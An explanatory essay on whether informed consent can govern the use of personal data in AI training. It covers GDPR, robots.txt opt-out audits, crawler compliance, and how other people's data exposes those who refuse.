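# Consent and Its Limits as a Standard for AI Training Data and Model Memorization

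## What does consent require, and how does personal data get into a model?

Informed consent is permission that a competent person gives freely, for a stated use, with an understanding of what that use involves. The person can usually withdraw it later. Doctors and medical researchers have worked under this standard for decades, and most privacy laws include some version of it, but companies that build AI models have mostly operated without it. Training data is the text, images, audio or conversations that a developer's software uses to set a model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output). Much of this material comes from people who never knew that anyone had copied it. Whether this wrongs them depends partly on the purpose of consent and partly on what happens to their data before and during training.

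### What consent does

In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) compared consent to magic because one person's decision alone changes what another person may do. For example, it can turn a trespass into a dinner party. Solove (2024) borrows this example for privacy law in *Murky Consent*.

Healey (2018) gives a more exact account in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action*. People have claims against one another, such as the claim that others not touch their body or property, and each claim gives other people a duty to the person who holds it. When X validly consents to something Y wants to do, X cancels Y's duty to X not to do it, so Y no longer wrongs X by doing it. Y may still be acting wrongly, though. In one of Healey's cases, X lets Y eat her salad, but Y has promised Z not to touch it, so Y still wrongs Z by eating it. In another, a patient agrees to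 either of two operations, and the surgeon still has a duty to the patient to perform the one the surgeon believes is better.

So a developer with one person's permission still has the same obligations to everyone else, and may still owe that person some care in handling the data. Healey's account also means that consent matters only where someone has a claim to waive. Someone who thinks nobody has a claim against a machine copying a public web page will therefore find the demand for consent misplaced. That view has roots in American law. As Pistilli and Trevelin (2025) recount in *Can AI be Consentful?*, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article founded the American right to privacy, held that the right ends once a person publishes the facts. By contrast, Article 4(1) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, defines personal data as any information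 relating to a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, with no exception for information already in public view.

### When consent is valid

Consent cancels a duty only if it is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists competence, information and voluntariness as the usual conditions for validity. Competence is the capacity to make the decision at hand. If a patient lacks it, the decision comes from a proxy or an earlier written directive.

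The information requirement is harder to define. A researcher can disclose everything and still be misunderstood. Many people who join drug trials, for example, do not understand that they may receive a placebo. Courts have used different tests of how much to disclose, asking what professionals customarily mention, what a reasonable person would want to know, or what this particular person would want to know. None of these tests requires disclosing every fact. Bioethicists also generally accept consent to a treatment whose side effects nobody has yet discovered. This matters for AI because developers cannot list everything a model will produce.

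A threat makes consent involuntary. Philosophers disagree about whether consent is valid when someone has no decent alternative, such as a poor patient who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if having no alternative invalidated consent, a rich patient could not validly accept the one unpleasant drug that would save her. One reply is that an offer invalidates consent only when the offer itself unfairly takes options away. Much online consent passes that test, though perhaps not consent to a dominant platform that makes access depend on data it does not need.

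Consent should also be specific, although no permission can describe an act in every detail. Bioethicists usually disapprove of a patient agreeing in advance to whatever the doctor thinks best. Whether consent can be withdrawn varies more. A person who has sold a car cannot take back the sale, but a patient or research participant can withdraw even after agreeing several times. Medical consent seems meant to give people continuing control over their bodies. Much of the argument about training data is about whether a person's data is more like their body or more like a car they can sell.

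Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes", the data subject being the person whom the data concerns. That person must signify agreement by a statement or a clear affirmative act, so silence does not count. Article 7(3) lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as agreeing, but processing that took place before the withdrawal stays lawful. This exception could matter a great deal for a model, because training may be over by the time anyone objects, whereas a company can simply stop sending letters to someone who leaves its mailing list.

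### From the clinic to the privacy notice

The Hippocratic Oath, in the version the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes, advised physicians to conceal most things from patients. Informed consent replaced that ethos during the twentieth century, partly because of the Nuremberg Code, which was a response to Nazi experiments. From the 1970s, bioethicists worked out in detail what makes consent valid.

Privacy law adopted the term "consent" in the same decade, though it did not simply copy the medical model. Tschider's *The Consent Myth* traces consent in American privacy law to tort and contract. A surgeon has to explain an operation and check that the patient understands, while a seller in most commercial transactions has no legal duty to disclose everything relevant or make sure the buyer understands it. Online privacy came to use the language of medical consent while roughly following commercial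 practice.

Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, traces the US approach to 1973, when a committee of the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, worried about computerised government records, proposed five principles of fair information practice. One required that people be able to stop an organisation from reusing, without their consent, information it had obtained for another purpose. Others dealt with secrecy, correction and the reliability of records. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, issued its own version for websites in 2000, it kept notice, choice, access and security but dropped the substantive concerns about whether data was reliable and used only for its stated purpose. A business could then use people's information largely as it liked, provided it told them and they kept using its site. Lawyers call this arrangement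 "notice and consent", or "notice and choice".

The FTC policed privacy notices by treating a broken promise in one as a deceptive trade practice. But the company wrote the promise, and its users often had little real choice. Susser gives the example of grandparents who must either accept a social network's policy or miss the pictures of their grandchildren. Under the American approach, as Solove describes it, a user who merely fails to opt out has consented. When a patient says nothing as a nurse approaches with a syringe, an established convention lets that silence count as consent, but it is hard to find such a convention for a privacy policy that the user has never opened.

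Solove (2012), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, gave the general approach its best-known name, "privacy self-management". The law gives people rights so that they can weigh the costs and benefits of each use of their information, and in Solove's summary, their consent then legitimises almost anything. The European version requires consent to be an affirmative act and treats it as one of several lawful grounds for processing, another being "legitimate interest", but it still leaves a great many decisions to the individual.

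### How a forum post becomes training data

Suppose a woman posts under a pseudonym on a public forum for people with epilepsy. She says that her seizures came back after she changed her medication and that her sister now drives her to work, and she names her town. She is writing for other patients, and for a while only they read her posts.

Some time later a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page. This is web scraping, the source of most large training sets. The crawler may belong to an AI developer or to an organisation that publishes copies for others to use. Either way, nobody tells her. If someone could work out who she is, her post is personal data under the GDPR, even if she used a pseudonym. The GDPR defines "processing" to include collecting, storing, adapting and using data, so the definition covers each of the steps that follow.

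Software then cleans the data by stripping out menus and page code, removing duplicates and spam, and sometimes looking for personal details to remove. Filters can catch phone numbers and email addresses because they have recognisable formats, but a sentence about seizures has no such format. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, write that datasets of this size inevitably contain personal data unless developers work to keep it out, and that researchers have found US Social Security numbers in some of them.

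The post then goes into pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The software cuts the post into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the software scores it by how much probability it gave to the token that the woman in fact wrote. For a post with tokens w₁ to wₙ, the total penalty is

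loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to n.

If the model gave "medication" a probability of 0.02 at the point where she used it, the word adds about 3.9 to the penalty (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.5, it would add only about 0.7. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty and moves on to other people's text.

After training, the model contains no entry for her post that an engineer could look up. The post has made small changes to a huge number of parameters, mixed with the changes made by everything else in the training data, and King and Saade note how difficult it is to isolate the effect of any single item. Usually her post only helps the model write plausibly about epilepsy. But a model can also reproduce a passage word for word, or help a user connect pseudonymous posts with a real name. When she published the post, she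 could not have known which of these would happen.

### Scraping, users' own data and licences

Her post could have reached the developer in other ways, and the chance of asking her would have been different in each.

A third party that scrapes web pages has no dealings with the people whose pages it copies. Researchers at the University of Washington built MegaFace, a database of more than 4 million facial images for training face recognition systems, partly from old photographs on the photo-sharing site Flickr. *New York Times* reporters traced some of the pictures of children back to the people who had posted them, many of whom were the children's parents. None of them had known that the pictures were in the database. Nobody had asked for their consent, so it would be odd to describe the problem as a defect in that consent.

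A company that trains on its own users' data can reach them, so it could easily ask for consent. The usual practice is instead notice and choice, with users opted in by default. Google and Meta hold large stores of user data, and chatbot developers collect more with every conversation. A study that King and Saade co-wrote found that six major US developers all use customers' chats for training by default. At least two major chatbots offer no way to opt out. The chat data can include uploaded photographs, documents and voice recordings, and many developers appear to keep chats indefinitely.

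A developer can pay whoever controls a collection for a licence, as Google did for the content of the discussion site Reddit, or get data from a broker. If the epilepsy forum signed a licensing deal, its operator would have agreed to it but the woman would not have, unless the terms she accepted when she joined count as agreement. The operator probably has her email address and could write to her, but the licence gives it no particular reason to.

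People are also most likely to confuse consent to the use of personal data with a copyright holder's permission when they discuss licensing. Broadly, copyright protects the wording of the post, and its holder, often a publisher, can sell it or license it permanently. A data protection claim belongs to the person the information is about, even if someone else wrote it, and under the GDPR that person can withdraw consent later. The woman's sister, for example, has no copyright in the post, yet it contains information about her. Pistilli and Trevelin grant that the two kinds of permission may differ, but they count the unlicensed use of copyrighted works as part of the same pattern of taking without asking. They may well be right about the pattern, but the remedies differ. A developer that has paid for every text in its collection has dealt with the copyright holders but, as with Healey's salad,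 may still owe something to the people the texts describe.

### The consent gap

Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that developers' failure to ask for consent is only part of the problem. People can agree to the initial use of their data, they write, but cannot meaningfully agree to everything a model might later produce from it. They call this difference a "consent gap" and divide it into three problems.

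The scope problem is that people cannot consent to uses they do not know about or cannot foresee. For example, a voice actor who records audiobooks might allow a developer to train a speech system for that purpose, and the system could then produce hate speech or a political endorsement in the actor's voice. Pistilli and Trevelin also count ordinary scraping as a scope problem, which blurs the argument a little, because scraping data without asking does not test whether consent works. The voice actor is a better example, but medicine accepts consent under considerable uncertainty, and a contract could forbid political uses by name. Showing that consent itself breaks down would require harms that no reasonable description of the use could have covered.

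The temporality problem is that consent is hard to withdraw once a model has been trained. A patient can leave a trial, but data that has shaped a model's parameters continues to influence its output, and removing that influence may mean retraining the model from the start. The link between the original permission and the current use also weakens each time developers modify a model after release, often without access to the original data, and each time a model's output ends up in a later model's training data.

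Pistilli and Trevelin use the term "autonomy trap" to mean that an act of self-determination can reduce a person's later freedom. For example, someone who shares their financial history helps build a lending system that may later class them as a bad risk. This looks like the weakest of the three, because plenty of valid choices narrow later ones, such as selling a car or signing an advance directive that binds a patient's future self. The trap seems to undermine consent only when people could not have foreseen the restriction, which is the scope problem again, or when the restriction falls on somebody who never agreed.

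Pistilli and Trevelin argue from concepts and examples and present no measurements. The size of the gap is an empirical question that depends on how many of the people in a training set a developer could have asked for consent, what a model can infer from their writing, how much of that writing it can reproduce, and whether anyone can extract it.

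## Can permission be obtained from everyone whose data is used?

A developer who wanted consent from everyone whose data is in a large training set would have to find each person, explain the use and wait for an answer. Nobody has a practical way to do this for scraped data.

### The cost of notice

Researchers had costed a much easier version of the task long before chatbots. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, asked in 2008 how long Americans would need to read the privacy policy of every website they visited, once a year. They took the policies of the 75 most popular sites, assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute and got an average of about 10 minutes per policy. They estimated that a typical user visited 1,462 different sites in a year. That comes to 244 hours, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. (The paper's conclusion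 gives about 201 hours, which does not fit these inputs.)

The number of sites is the least certain input, because McDonald and Cranor had no annual count and scaled up a monthly one. But even half as many sites would mean about three working weeks of reading a year.

Unlike their imaginary reader, who knew which policies to look up, the woman on the epilepsy forum doesn't know which crawlers have copied her post. In *The Great Scrape*, Solove and Hartzog (2025) argue that scraping conflicts with nearly every principle of privacy law, including consent. They consider it impractical for a scraper to get a clear "yes" from each person. The Dutch data protection authority has concluded that legitimate interest is in practice the only legal basis for private scraping.

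Websites could easily get something that looks like consent by adding an "accept" button, and then sell the data or access to it. Solove and Hartzog think this would be no improvement, since people click without understanding and the real bargain would be between the website and the developer. One could reply that this objection applies only to bad questions, and that a forum could send its members a short, specific question. Solove and Hartzog doubt that any question could make consent meaningful when the uses are so many and so unspecified. That seems right for a general-purpose model, but less clearly right for a tool that only transcribes speech.

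### Ten people in one thread

Suppose the operator of the epilepsy forum asks its members for permission. Most of their posts are part of a conversation, so several people may have to agree before a single thread can be used. If ten people posted in a thread and each agrees independently with probability p, the chance that all ten agree is p¹⁰, which is about 35% at p = 0.9 and about 0.1%, or one in 1,024, at p = 0.5. For an even chance of keeping the thread, p would have to be about 0.93.

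The operator can keep far fewer threads when many members don't reply. If nine in ten members would agree but only half of them still read email at the address they signed up with, p falls to 0.45 and the operator can keep about one thread in 3,000.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but people who talk to each other probably have similar views. If the members of a thread always answered alike, a 90% rate of agreement would preserve 90% of threads. The calculation also assumes that the whole thread is deleted if any participant refuses or does not answer. The operator could instead delete only those people's posts. But if the woman refuses and a friend agrees, the friend's reply ("so sorry the seizures are back") stays in.

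### A signal from the website

Developers and website operators have settled on a text file called robots.txt as a substitute for asking people. A website's operator puts the file at the root of the site and lists crawlers by name, with the parts of the site each should avoid. To keep out GPTBot, the crawler that OpenAI uses to collect training data, the operator writes one line with that name and another that disallows everything. The convention dates from 1994, when people worried that crawlers would overload servers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body, formalised it in 2022 and specified that the rules do not authorise or prevent access, so a crawler can read the file and ignore it.

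A site's operator decides which crawlers its robots.txt file allows. As Solove and Hartzog point out, individuals have no control over these files on the sites that hold their data. The operator of a patient forum may welcome every crawler so that patients can find it, whatever the members think.

The file is also a clumsy way to express a preference about AI. It identifies crawlers, but most people who object to AI training object to how their data is used. Some developers now run separate crawlers for separate purposes. OpenAI, for example, uses OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User to fetch a page when a user asks for it, so a site can refuse training and still appear in search answers. But the site's operator has to know every developer's current crawler names. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for both consent and payment, objects that site owners are using a preference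 signal as a licensing system.

Newer signals instead specify how data may be used. In 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a line for robots.txt that reads "ai-train=no". Another signal, TDMRep, lets an operator reserve rights over text and data mining for a whole site or in the code of a single page. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, a legal blog post, lists several more and calls the landscape fragmented. Keller and Thomson are drafting common terms for the IETF in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026). The text was still a draft in August 2026, after the working group had removed many of the contentious terms (IETF, 2026).

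A forum could in principle use page-level signals to let each member choose whether to allow training on their own posts. The people members write about, such as the woman's sister, would still not have that choice.

### How many sites refuse

The best-known audit of these signals is *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that studies the origins of training data. It examined 14,000 web domains behind three widely used collections of training text (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma) and used archived pages to trace each site's rules back to 2016.

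In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens in these collections came from sites whose robots.txt fully barred at least one major AI or archiving organisation. By April 2024, the share was 5–7%. Among the roughly 2,000 largest sources in each collection, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. The increase was largest for news sites, from 3% of their tokens to nearly 45%.

These figures count a site as restricted if it barred any one of the organisations, so they overstate what a particular developer would lose by complying. In the largest C4 sources, sites representing 25.9% of tokens barred OpenAI, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic and 4.1% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues suspect that many operators did not know the names of the smaller developers' crawlers. Some operators got the names wrong, and 4.5% of sites blocked "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic does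 not recognise as its own, but not its real crawler.

Terms of service were stricter. Sites whose terms restrict crawling or AI use supplied about 45% of C4, give or take roughly 15 percentage points. A site's terms often conflicted with its robots.txt file, and most crawlers ignore terms.

For *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) crawled 3.4 million sites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany in October 2026. The share that opted out of AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Popular sites opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest. The overall rates are probably too low, because Lawenda took the lists of sites from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web that rarely includes sites that block its crawler. The rate was 4.30% in a random sample from the Slovak domain registry, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl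 list.

Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, read the files of 569 start-up companies in the same month. Only 3.2% blocked a training crawler, and 82.1% did not mention any AI crawler. Start-ups want people to find them, and Mehri and colleagues run a company that measures visibility in AI answers, so the results are weak evidence about the web in general. None of the later figures shows whether refusals have risen since 2024, because they count websites rather than tokens and cover different populations.

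Lawenda found that software companies' default settings accounted for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list. Nearly all of these came from Shoptet, which provides software for online shops and seems to have added "ai-train=no" to its standard file in August or September 2026. Thousands of shops refused AI training without their owners doing anything. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent", though it seems generous to call it consent when the owner may not know about it. The lack of an opt-out on the other 96% of Czech sites is equally weak evidence that anyone agreed to AI training.

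### Whether crawlers comply

In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether crawlers obey robots.txt on a busy university website. They posted four versions of the site's robots.txt file for two weeks each. The mildest was the site's normal file, and the strictest disallowed the whole site for all but eight crawlers. Under the strictest version, a compliant crawler would request only the robots.txt file, so they measured the share of each crawler's requests that were for that file.

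OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot scored 100% for compliance. Bytespider, run by TikTok's owner ByteDance, scored 2.8%, though ByteDance had never promised to comply. When the robots.txt file allowed crawlers into only one section of the site, all of ClaudeBot's requests stayed within the rules, but only 31% of GPTBot's did. Fifteen of the 47 crawlers in the strict test never requested the file.

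This evidence comes from one website and covers only crawlers that identified themselves. Kim and colleagues also found signs of scrapers impersonating permitted crawlers. The results suggest that an operator can keep out some of the best-known developers by banning them outright, but has much less assurance of keeping out everyone else.

More recent figures come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and so has an interest in the problem. Digiday reported TollBit's finding that 30% of AI bots' scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 violated a site's robots.txt file. For the first half of 2026, according to PPC Land (2026), TollBit found that about 15% of the page-fetching agents it could identify had reached forbidden pages on European sites. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of scrapes, while the second is a share of agents and excludes training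 crawlers.

Even if every crawler obeys a website's refusal, the refusal only affects future visits. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, four years before OpenAI announced GPTBot, so no website could have refused GPTBot by name at the time.

### Companies that could ask

The large chatbot developers that train on customers' chats by default could ask for permission first. So could other companies that have instead changed the small print. Solove and Hartzog describe how X revised its privacy notice to cover AI training and how Amazon announced plans to train on its users' data. In 2023 Zoom quietly changed its notice so that users agreed to such training, then backed down when people found out.

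Developers could defend these defaults by pointing out that users can opt out, but how much that option matters depends on how many people would ever change the setting. Lawenda's data on website owners are a rough guide. Opt-outs that the software company had switched on were present on 60% to 95% of its customers' sites, while opt-outs that owners had to switch on themselves were present on at most 2.1%. The owners of a Polish web shop and a German blog may differ in other ways, but their opinions of AI probably don't explain a gap that large. A low opt-out rate among chatbot users would therefore be weak evidence that they are happy to contribute.

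Chatbot developers could easily ask users at sign-up whether their data may be used for training, with neither answer selected in advance. Cloudflare similarly asks the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. Developers would probably collect less data if they asked, which gives them a commercial reason not to ask but doesn't make asking impossible.

### Openly licensed text

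Another reply to the practical objection is that developers could do without data they lack permission to use. In 2025 researchers released the Common Pile, about 8 terabytes of text that is in the public domain or under an open licence (one that lets anyone reuse a work). It draws on 30 sources, including research papers, books, code and government documents. The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. The models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computation.

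So a developer can build a competent language model without using unlicensed copyrighted text. But Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, and today's leading models are far more capable. The Common Pile does not show whether anyone could reach their level with openly licensed text alone.

Using only openly licensed or public-domain material does not solve the problem of consent to the use of personal data. An open licence, like a paid one, comes from the copyright holder, not from the people a text describes. The current Creative Commons licences, the most common kind, expressly exclude privacy and publicity rights. Many of the Flickr photographs in the MegaFace database carried Creative Commons licences, but the licences did not protect the children pictured. With public-domain text, there may have been no permission from anyone. American federal court opinions, for example, are not copyrighted,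 yet they can contain a litigant's medical history.

Someone who openly licensed a blog post in 2010 agreed to reuse in general but may not have had AI training in mind, so it is at least doubtful that the license amounts to specific, informed consent to that use.

### Who drops out

If developers used only data that came with permission, they would lose the data of people and organisations that refuse, who would not be a random selection. Longpre and colleagues expect crawlers that respect robots.txt to collect less from news sites, forums and social media and proportionally more from shops and company websites. In *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao compared reputable news sites with sites known for misinformation. According to Lawenda's summary of their results, 60.0% of the reputable sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared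 with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. A developer who treated the absence of a block as permission would therefore get a larger share of news from misinformation sites than one who ignored the files.

Solove and Hartzog similarly worry that if European law stopped scraping and American law did not, models would learn mostly from Americans. They add that stopping scraping would favor the biggest platforms, which already hold huge stores of their users' data. Partly for these reasons, they oppose a complete ban and would instead permit scraping of personal data where it serves the public interest, with safeguards.

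The same thing can happen with individuals. Suppose 1% of the posts on a large general forum are by people with epilepsy, and that 30% of them agree to AI training because they worry about employers, while 60% of everyone else agrees. The share of posts by people with epilepsy in the consented data is

(0.01 × 0.3) / (0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.6) ≈ 0.5%.

Half of their posts are gone, and a model trained on the remaining data would probably learn less about living with the condition. The developer could count each remaining post twice, but this would correct only the total. The people with most to lose from exposure may have had different experiences from those who agreed, and no weighting can restore what they would have written.

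It is uncertain how much any of this would harm a model. Longpre and colleagues measured what sites restricted but did not train a model on the remaining data. They found that news sites supplied nearly 40% of the tokens from C4's largest sources, while fewer than 1% of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled seemed to be about news. Losing a lot of news text might therefore matter less than its volume suggests, although the conversations came from a service on a technical website, whose users may have been unusual. Scraping without permission also creates bias, since it overrepresents the people who write the most online. A developer worried about missing groups could ask some of their members to contribute and pay them for it, though this would cost more than scraping.

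## What does one person's consent reveal about other people?

Even if the woman on the epilepsy forum refuses consent and the developer deletes all her posts, the developer can still learn a good deal about her from the data of patients who agreed. This is one of two aggregation effects, in which combined data reveals what no single item does. The other involves only her own data, and consent protects her somewhat better against it.

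### Many facts about one person

Suppose her town has 20,000 adults, of whom 1% have epilepsy, and half of those are women. The post about her seizures could then describe about 100 people. If other posts under the same pseudonym show that she is in her thirties (one adult in six, say) and works in a school (one in 20), the combined facts fit only about one person, although no single fact would have identified her.

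*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2023) describes the best-known real case of re-identification, which means linking nameless data back to a person. In the late 1990s, Massachusetts released the hospital records of about 135,000 state employees and their dependents for research, after deleting names, addresses and Social Security numbers. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney matched the remaining details with other records and found the governor's medical history. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already warned in a 1983 ruling on the census that there is no such thing as "irrelevant data".

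Consent can in principle cover this effect, because all the facts are about the person giving it. A developer could ask for consent to use her posts as a whole and explain that together they may identify her. She would find the risk hard to judge, since it depends on what else about her is online, but she would make the decision herself.

### The tyranny of the minority

When data from people who consent exposes people who refuse, those who consent make the decision for those who refuse. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the "tyranny of the minority". Their example is Target, an American retailer that wanted to identify its pregnant customers. A few had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts worked out which shopping habits set those women apart, then searched everyone else's purchases for the same habits.

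Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that a person's refusal matters less the closer the people who agree come to being a representative sample. To estimate a percentage to within one point, 95% of the time, a company needs about 9,600 randomly chosen people, whether they come from a city or a continent. A platform with 100 million users could therefore make this estimate even if 99.99% of them refused, as long as the rest were a random sample. Predicting things about individuals takes more data, but large platforms have it. Mühlhoff points out that even if only a small share of Facebook's more than two billion users state their sexual orientation, the company has several million examples to learn from.

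The people who consent are not a random sample, so a rule learned from their data may be less accurate for people who refuse. This gives those who refuse little protection, because a company may apply the rule to them anyway and make wrong predictions about them.

### How much a refusal still protects

A simple model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Let everyone have some trait, such as a health risk score, measured on a scale where its variance is 1. Let the correlation between any two people's traits be r, and let the traits follow a joint normal distribution. If n other people reveal theirs, the variance left in the best estimate of a refuser's trait is

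1 − n·r² / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Others who reveal their trait | r = 0.05 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.10 |
| No limit | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

One can think of each person's trait as the sum of a part that everyone shares and a part that is theirs alone, with r as the shared part's portion of the variance. Enough data from other people will reveal the shared part completely but not the individual part, so at least 1 − r of the variance will remain unexplained.

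Most of the loss comes from the first few people who share. With r = 0.3, the first person to share removes 0.09 of the uncertainty about the refuser, and the hundredth removes about 0.00007. For large n, each further person removes roughly (1 − r)/n². If one of the hundred changes her mind, the refuser gains almost no protection, although the refuser would be fully protected if all hundred did.

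Better consent forms therefore probably would not help much here. King and Meinhardt (2024), in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, accept that individual data rights cannot deal with harms to society as a whole, but still recommend that companies collect data only from people who opt in. An opt-in rule that cut the number of sharers from 1,000 to 100 would raise the refuser's remaining uncertainty only from 0.701 to 0.707. The rule would give far more protection to the 900 people whose own records stayed out.

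The same figures also count against the more alarming versions of the argument. At r = 0.3, the typical error in guessing the refuser's trait never falls by more than about 16%, and two strangers rarely resemble each other even that closely. But the model leaves out what the company already knows about the refuser. Suppose her purchases correlate at 0.8 with the trait. A company that has learned this relationship from other customers can cut its uncertainty about her to 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, even though she never disclosed the trait. Target was in this position, and so is any company with a record of someone's behaviour and a large group of other people to compare it with.

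### Why personal data is so cheap

The formula is a special case of a result that Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) prove in *Too Much Data*, which studies what happens when people sell data that also reveals something about others. Economists call a harm to someone outside a deal an externality.

In the paper's opening example, a platform buys data from two people whose traits are almost perfectly correlated. Full information about each is worth 1 to the platform. The first person values her privacy at 0.5, so she sells. The platform now knows nearly everything about the second person, who has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But her data also reveals the first person's trait, so the first person's price falls too, and the platform gets both sets of data almost free. If the second person valued her privacy at 10, the platform would gain 2 and the two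 people would lose a total of 10.5, for almost no payment.

A platform only has to pay each seller enough to make her indifferent between selling her data and keeping it. Her price is the value she puts on her privacy multiplied by the extra information her data reveals about her. It leaves out what her data reveals about everyone else, so it is lower than the cost to society. It also falls as other people share, because their data has already revealed some of her information. In a version of the model with two people who value their privacy equally and some noise in the data, the platform pays less in total for both people's data than for one person's alone once the correlation between their data passes about 0.85.

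Giving away data for nothing is therefore poor evidence that people don't care about privacy, since they may care a lot but think refusing would achieve little. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that competition between platforms does not solve the problem, and that shutting down a data market can leave society better off if the market exposes enough people who value their privacy highly. But the market works efficiently if those people's traits are uncorrelated with anyone else's.

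*Too Much Data* is a theoretical paper, and its most striking results depend on strong correlations. In the noise-free model above, with r = 0.3, a person whose hundred neighbours have all sold their data still has 71% of her information left to sell, so her price should fall by less than a third. As a remedy, Acemoglu and colleagues propose an intermediary that transforms each person's data to remove whatever it reveals about others. That might suit a shop that wants to know one customer's tastes, but it would be much less useful to an AI developer, because a model learns mainly from what people have in common.

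### Relatives in DNA databases

Researchers have measured the effect in genetics. Consumer DNA companies compare their customers' genomes to find relatives, and the police have used some of these databases to identify suspects through distant cousins. In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) analysed the data of 1.28 million people and projected that about 60% of searches for a person of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative, which in theory is enough to identify the person. As Science News reported in *Genealogy databases could reveal the identity of most Americans*, they estimated that family trees and basic demographic facts could narrow the source of an anonymous sample to one or two people. A database of about 3 million people would be enough to identify virtually any American of European descent.

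Third cousins share about 0.8% of their DNA on average. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphisms in Distant Kinship Inference and Forensic Genetic Genealogy* (Becerra-Loaiza, González-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula, in which each step from parent to child halves the expected share. Third cousins are eight steps apart through each of two common ancestors, so their expected share is 2 × (1/2)⁸. In the model above, a link this weak would reveal almost nothing about a trait. But a few long stretches of matching DNA can be enough to place someone in a family tree, and a person has many distant cousins. If she has 200 relatives at this distance or closer, and each has a 1% chance of being in the database, there is a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance that it includes at least one of them. Her family would stay out of the database only if all 200 refused.

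*Bridging Disciplines to Form a New One* reports that the four largest consumer DNA databases together held over 41 million people by July 2022, although some people have probably taken more than one test. A match does not identify anyone by itself. Becerra-Loaiza and colleagues describe it as an investigative lead, since some distant relatives share no detectable DNA, and investigators still have to reconstruct the family tree and confirm the result with a separate test.

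One could try to widen consent to include the family. *My sister's keeper?*, a 2008 study of how much one sibling's genome reveals about another's, raises the possibility of asking research participants to talk to particular relatives before they disclose anything. This seems workable for a sister but not for third cousins, whom most people could not name.

### Relations between strangers

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues that data links strangers much as it links cousins, and that companies collect it largely for that reason. *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (Viljoen, 2021) distinguishes the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the "horizontal" relations among people who share some feature. Privacy law deals almost entirely with the vertical kind.

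In one of her hypothetical cases, Adam, a former gang member, posts photographs of his tattoos on a site for enthusiasts and labels them as gang-related, hoping to help identify other members. A company buys the site and uses the photographs to develop a recognition tool for the police, who detain Ben because he has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to share the pictures and approves of how the police use them, so giving him stronger rights over his data would not help Ben. In Healey's terms, Adam has cancelled a duty that others had to him, but he has no power to cancel what they owe Ben. Viljoen makes the same point in *Data Governance for a Society of Equals*, where she imagines giving Google her data under "gold standard consent" and notes that the company could still use it to profile other people.

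Viljoen agrees that Ben suffers an externality but finds the word too weak, because a data company wants the information about Ben, whereas a factory owner would gladly get rid of the factory's pollution. This is a good objection to comparing data with pollution, but it applies less to Acemoglu and colleagues. The platform in their model also pays for data because of what it reveals about other people.

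To show how data use can worsen inequality, Viljoen imagines Alice, who installs a video doorbell and shares its alerts with the local police. Neither of Alice's neighbours agreed to the surveillance, but it puts Cara, who is Black, at greater risk of violence than Beatrice, who is white. No consent form gives Cara any say in this. Viljoen argues that a use of data that deepens an existing injustice is wrong for that reason, even if the benefit to everyone else outweighs the harm to Cara.

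Mühlhoff similarly argues that when enough other people also share their data, each user who consents is making a decision on behalf of people who may suffer discrimination because of it. He proposes a new kind of protection, "predictive privacy". Someone violates it by predicting personal information about a person or group, without their knowledge or against their will, in a way that could lead to unequal treatment. The prediction doesn't have to be correct, since a person can also lose a job over a wrong one.

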